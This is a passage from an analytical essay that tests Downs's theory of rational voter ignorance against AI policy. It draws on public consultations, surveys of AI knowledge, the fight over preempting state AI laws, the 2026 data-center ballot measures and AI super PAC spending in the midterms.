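*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied one public consultation on AI, open to anyone, in each of three countries. The United States received 326 comments, Australia 510 and Colombia 73. The US total is about one comment per million residents, which is roughly what Downs would expect. But Aaronson and Moreno put much of the blame on governments, which did little to publicize the consultations or to prepare people to answer. Many citizens probably didn't know they could comment, rather than deciding it wasn't worth their time. Companies didn't send most of the comments either. In the United States, individuals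 sent 74% and firms 9%, yet officials showed little sign of responding to what the public told them.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers began with 13,698 comments and set aside 10,452, mainly because they were too short to contain much substance. Individuals had sent about four-fifths of the short ones. Further exclusions left 2,664 comments. Among these, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

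This is evidence against one version of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. It is weaker evidence about who gets the policies they want, because Tran and colleagues measured what commenters cited rather than what agencies did with it. A company may be able to influence an agency without citing technical material if it can meet with officials, or if only it knows the important facts.

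### Explanations that do not depend on voters

AI policy fits Downs's theory well in some respects. Technical rules take longer to understand, and voters have fewer cues when the parties have not taken clear sides. Voters also have little reason to study AI policy if the parties would treat AI in much the same way. In the earlier example, ten hours of reading by an altruist in one of the closest states was worth $6,000 to other people. If the parties' AI policies differed by only $10 a person instead of $1,000, that value would fall to $60, well below the $250 cost.

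But weak oversight of AI has other possible causes. One is that legislators and officials don't understand the technology either. Dickinson cites a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, that describes "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and attributes it to uncompetitive pay. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments have trouble turning legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. If officials leave the job to industry, private companies end up making decisions about values that the public should make. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in the outcome.

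Well-informed voters would not remove this difficulty, since a legislature could know exactly what the public wanted and still not know how to write the rule. But voters' indifference may make it worse. If Culpepper is right, politicians don't become experts on issues that get little public attention, because they gain nothing by it.

Competition with China is another possible reason for light regulation. A legislator may sincerely believe that strict rules would help a rival country, and well-informed voters might agree. The argument also serves companies' interests. Birhane and colleagues list national interest as one of the three most common justifications in cases of capture, along with the claims that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. In March 2025, Dickinson notes, OpenAI called its Chinese competitor DeepSeek "state-controlled" and urged the US government to ban its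 models. Lobbyists' use of the argument doesn't show whether it is the real reason for a policy, because an argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct.

The speed of change might also be enough by itself to explain light regulation. Rules take time to write, and AI may have changed before they take effect. Callander draws on work by the economist Joshua Gans, who identified conditions in which it is best to let an industry grow despite the risks, because people can learn about the harms only through use. Under those conditions, light regulation would be good policy rather than a sign of ignorance or capture.

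Lobbying can move policy even if the public is not ignorant. In *Investing in Influence*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2023) use a formal model to show that persuasive lobbying can pull policy away from what the majority wants, even though interest groups have reasons to move toward the majority's position. Differences in resources and organization can be enough to produce one-sided results.

### Three predictions

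If voters' ignorance and indifference are an important cause of the industry's influence, we would expect most people to know little about AI policy, including many who feel strongly about AI. This prediction is the easiest to meet and the least informative, because people might know little if they have decided that learning about the subject is not worth the effort, have never heard of it, or trust someone else to follow it.

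If the theory is right, industry should also usually get its way on obscure questions, such as which models a law covers or what a company must put in a safety report. But a shortage of expertise in government would explain such a pattern equally well.

The most useful prediction of rational ignorance is that companies lose much of their advantage once an issue becomes visible and voters start to care about it. If companies' influence came instead from a shortage of experts, competition with China or the speed of change, there would be no reason to expect this, since a rule on chatbots for children is just as technical after a front-page story as before. Downs's account of persuasion makes this prediction harder to test, because companies can respond to public attention by spending more to win over uncertain voters. The clearest evidence would come from issues on which the industry spent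 heavily and voters already cared about the result.

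## What surveys and the 2026 elections show about AI

### Strong views and little knowledge

If rational ignorance explains weak oversight of AI, most people should know little about the subject, including many who feel strongly about it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa et al., 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. It asked how language models such as ChatGPT work and offered three answers: they use prediction techniques, follow predefined rules, or have a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, even though a correct answer could earn them a small payment. Random guessing would have scored 33%, so many people must have shared a mistaken idea of how the models work, and shared errors don't cancel out across a large electorate.

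People had opinions all the same. About 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Since 76% got the question about language models wrong, at least 40% must have got it wrong and still wanted intervention. (These figures come from the 3,304 people who saw no political message during the survey.)

Voters don't need to know how a language model works to decide whether AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. But if three-quarters of people get such a basic question about language models wrong, few are likely to know which models a state law covers.

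Battiston and colleagues also offered people a choice of three petitions on Change.org, one optimistic about AI and automation, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. This looks like a small collective action problem, since signing takes a minute and most people who were willing to sign left it to others. Timing may explain part of the drop, because the polling company would not let the researchers offer the link until the end of the survey, when some people had probably lost interest. The researchers calculate that even 3% would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States.

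Before they mentioned the petitions, the researchers had randomly assigned people to read a statement by a fictitious politician or no statement. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and the balanced one combined the two. Compared with reading nothing, the effects in percentage points were:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
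|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Even the pessimistic statement, which made people much more likely to mention job losses, did not make them more willing to sign. This is some evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' advice that campaigners raise AI's salience by talking about jobs, although one invented speech is very different from a real campaign. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again, and the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Battiston and colleagues think results like these help explain why politicians had been slow to take up the subject.

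By 2026 many politicians had taken up AI as an issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor with campaign ads about AI or the accountability of technology companies. By some estimates, the ads cost about $60 million. Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies ran only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep campaigning on these issues, so it has a reason to make the trend look large. But campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so this many probably wouldn't have bought the ads if they thought voters didn't care. The ads most often linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Voters may have cared about AI only because it seemed to raise their bills.

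Polls on regulation are a poorer guide to how much AI matters to voters, because someone can tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation and then not consider the issue when voting. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites two such polls. In a May 2025 survey, more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. In a December 2025 poll, supporters of more AI regulation outnumbered opponents by 48 points.

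Few people took part in the three government consultations on AI that Aaronson and Moreno studied. In Colombia, academics sent 58% of the 73 responses, and Aaronson and Moreno classed only one respondent as a private individual. That fits Downs's view that influencing a policy takes expertise few people have. The US consultation fits it less well, because most of the comments came from individuals even though the subject, AI models whose parameters anyone can download, was technical. Australia also held a virtual town hall and several roundtables, with a combined attendance of 549. More people may take part when they can talk instead of writing a submission, though Aaronson and Moreno could not check who attended.

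### The fight over state AI laws

The theory also predicts that industry will usually get its way on obscure questions. Preemption, in which a national law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject, is obscure to most voters but matters a lot to AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that a single national framework is the central demand of the industry's political groups. The companies argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

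The AI industry lost its first attempt to block state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. Few voters can have followed the vote closely, so public attention is not a very convincing explanation. More likely, the industry lost because other organized groups opposed it. State officials stood to lose power, and consumer advocates had spent years working for state laws. Olson's theory allows for this, because these are also small groups with a lot at stake. Senators risked little by siding with them, since most voters told pollsters they favored state regulation.

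Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that the industry's Republican allies were circulating new preemption language by November 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier argue that this gave the industry one of its main priorities against the wishes of both voters and Congress. Trump did not need a vote in Congress to issue the order, and he cannot run for reelection.

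But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Six months after Trump's order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025.

The AI industry would now have to give up more to get Congress to preempt state AI laws. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting national ones in their place. In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a House bill that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate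 negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by the end of November.

The industry has therefore won less than we would expect on an issue that so few voters follow. Growing public attention may have made preemption harder to achieve, but the AI safety failures of 2026 may have done so too, since they could have changed legislators' minds without any pressure from voters.

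### The White House Accord

Those failures also led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump announced on September 29, 2026, with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it makes industry self-regulation Washington's official response. The one-page accord sets out four layers of checks on the companies, with roles for independent boards and outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding," but the commitments are voluntary.

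Companies that wanted light regulation came much closer to getting it through the accord than they had in Congress, although a voluntary pact cannot override state laws. The signatories wanted different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start," while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

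The public could easily have heard about the accord, since Trump presented it to reporters at the White House. Its effect depends on less visible details, such as who chooses the evaluators and what happens when they find a problem. Based on Culpepper's account of quiet politics, we would expect the industry to get its way on these details. But a government with few AI experts might leave them to companies even if voters were watching closely.

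### The votes on data centers

The most useful prediction is that companies lose much of their advantage once voters care about an issue. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts 45 measures.

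Voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). They were also worried about pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). The data centers had few votes on their side because they employ few people, as Callander pointed out.

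Downs's calculation helps explain why people knew enough to vote on this. Suppose 10,000 people vote in a town, the measure is equally likely to get any share from 40% to 60%, and a data center would add $20 a month to a household's electricity bill for ten years. The chance of a decisive vote is about 1 in 2,000, and the stake is $2,400. If studying the measure improves a voter's chance of choosing correctly by 0.2, as in the earlier example, then studying is worth 24 cents. That is 1,200 times the return in a presidential election, but it still justifies only about 35 seconds of reading. Residents hardly needed to read, though, because they could see the construction site, open their electricity bills and talk to their neighbors. Downs would call all of this free information.

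These votes are weaker evidence about AI policy than their lopsided results suggest. People can oppose a nearby data center without having any view on how companies should test AI models, and residents often object to large construction projects of any kind. Campaigners also have more reason to put a measure on the ballot where they expect to win. The evidence would be stronger if the AI industry had spent heavily against these measures and lost anyway, but its best-known political groups concentrated on candidates.

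In some places the issue reached state politics. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which researchers project will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium on data centers until legislators could pass restrictions. Industries can usually obtain favors like a sales tax exemption quietly, but candidates in Texas campaigned against this one.

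### The AI super PACs

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described the midterms as the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. Much of the industry's money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave Public First $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

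Spending totals differ because they cover different things. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, had recorded $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent in federal races by mid-August. By the election, the tracker had counted $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million, but $170 million of that came from cryptocurrency super PACs. In July, CNBC put spending across the AI sector in the "hundreds of millions," far more than the tracker had recorded a month later.

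The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total for the race, $21.3 million, which is 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

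Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, also campaigned on AI safety, and the side that spent more lost. The result therefore does not show that voters rejected AI regulation or prove that industry money can defeat it. Leading the Future may still have warned other legislators what could happen to them if they proposed a bill like Bores's. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI, saying in an Intercept interview that it "really served to elevate the issue" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

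After the primaries, the super PACs mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. If so, this supports the prediction, since companies were avoiding races where voters could punish a candidate for taking the companies' side.

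AI groups may have been copying a strategy that seemed to work for Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency super PAC, in 2024, rather than retreating from angry voters. White describes how cryptocurrency super PACs spread money among candidates almost certain to win, which rewards loyal politicians and makes the groups' record look impressive. When Fairshake used the strategy again, it backed the winner in all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

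The super PACs' support could itself become a cue for voters. Tech Oversight found an ad in North Carolina that attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having their support. In South Carolina's Senate race, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline," and Graham lost. The $4.8 million was the most the industry spent on a competitive general election race, and about 6% of the $79 million total. That is more than the 5% Sledge reported for all contested races, so either the groups spent much of the money in the last days of the campaign or the ratings he used did not count the race as contested.

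Democrats did well almost everywhere, which weakens South Carolina as evidence for the prediction. They won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally of the closest races that Stan cites. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI policy, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly attributes the Democratic victories to anger over data centers. If that is right, AI was one cause of the swing, but its effect is hard to separate from the swing as a whole.

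The cryptocurrency industry's experience in Ohio suggests how much the national mood matters. Fairshake took credit when the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024, a good year for Republicans. When Brown ran again in 2026, the industry spent $64 million to defeat him, but he won.
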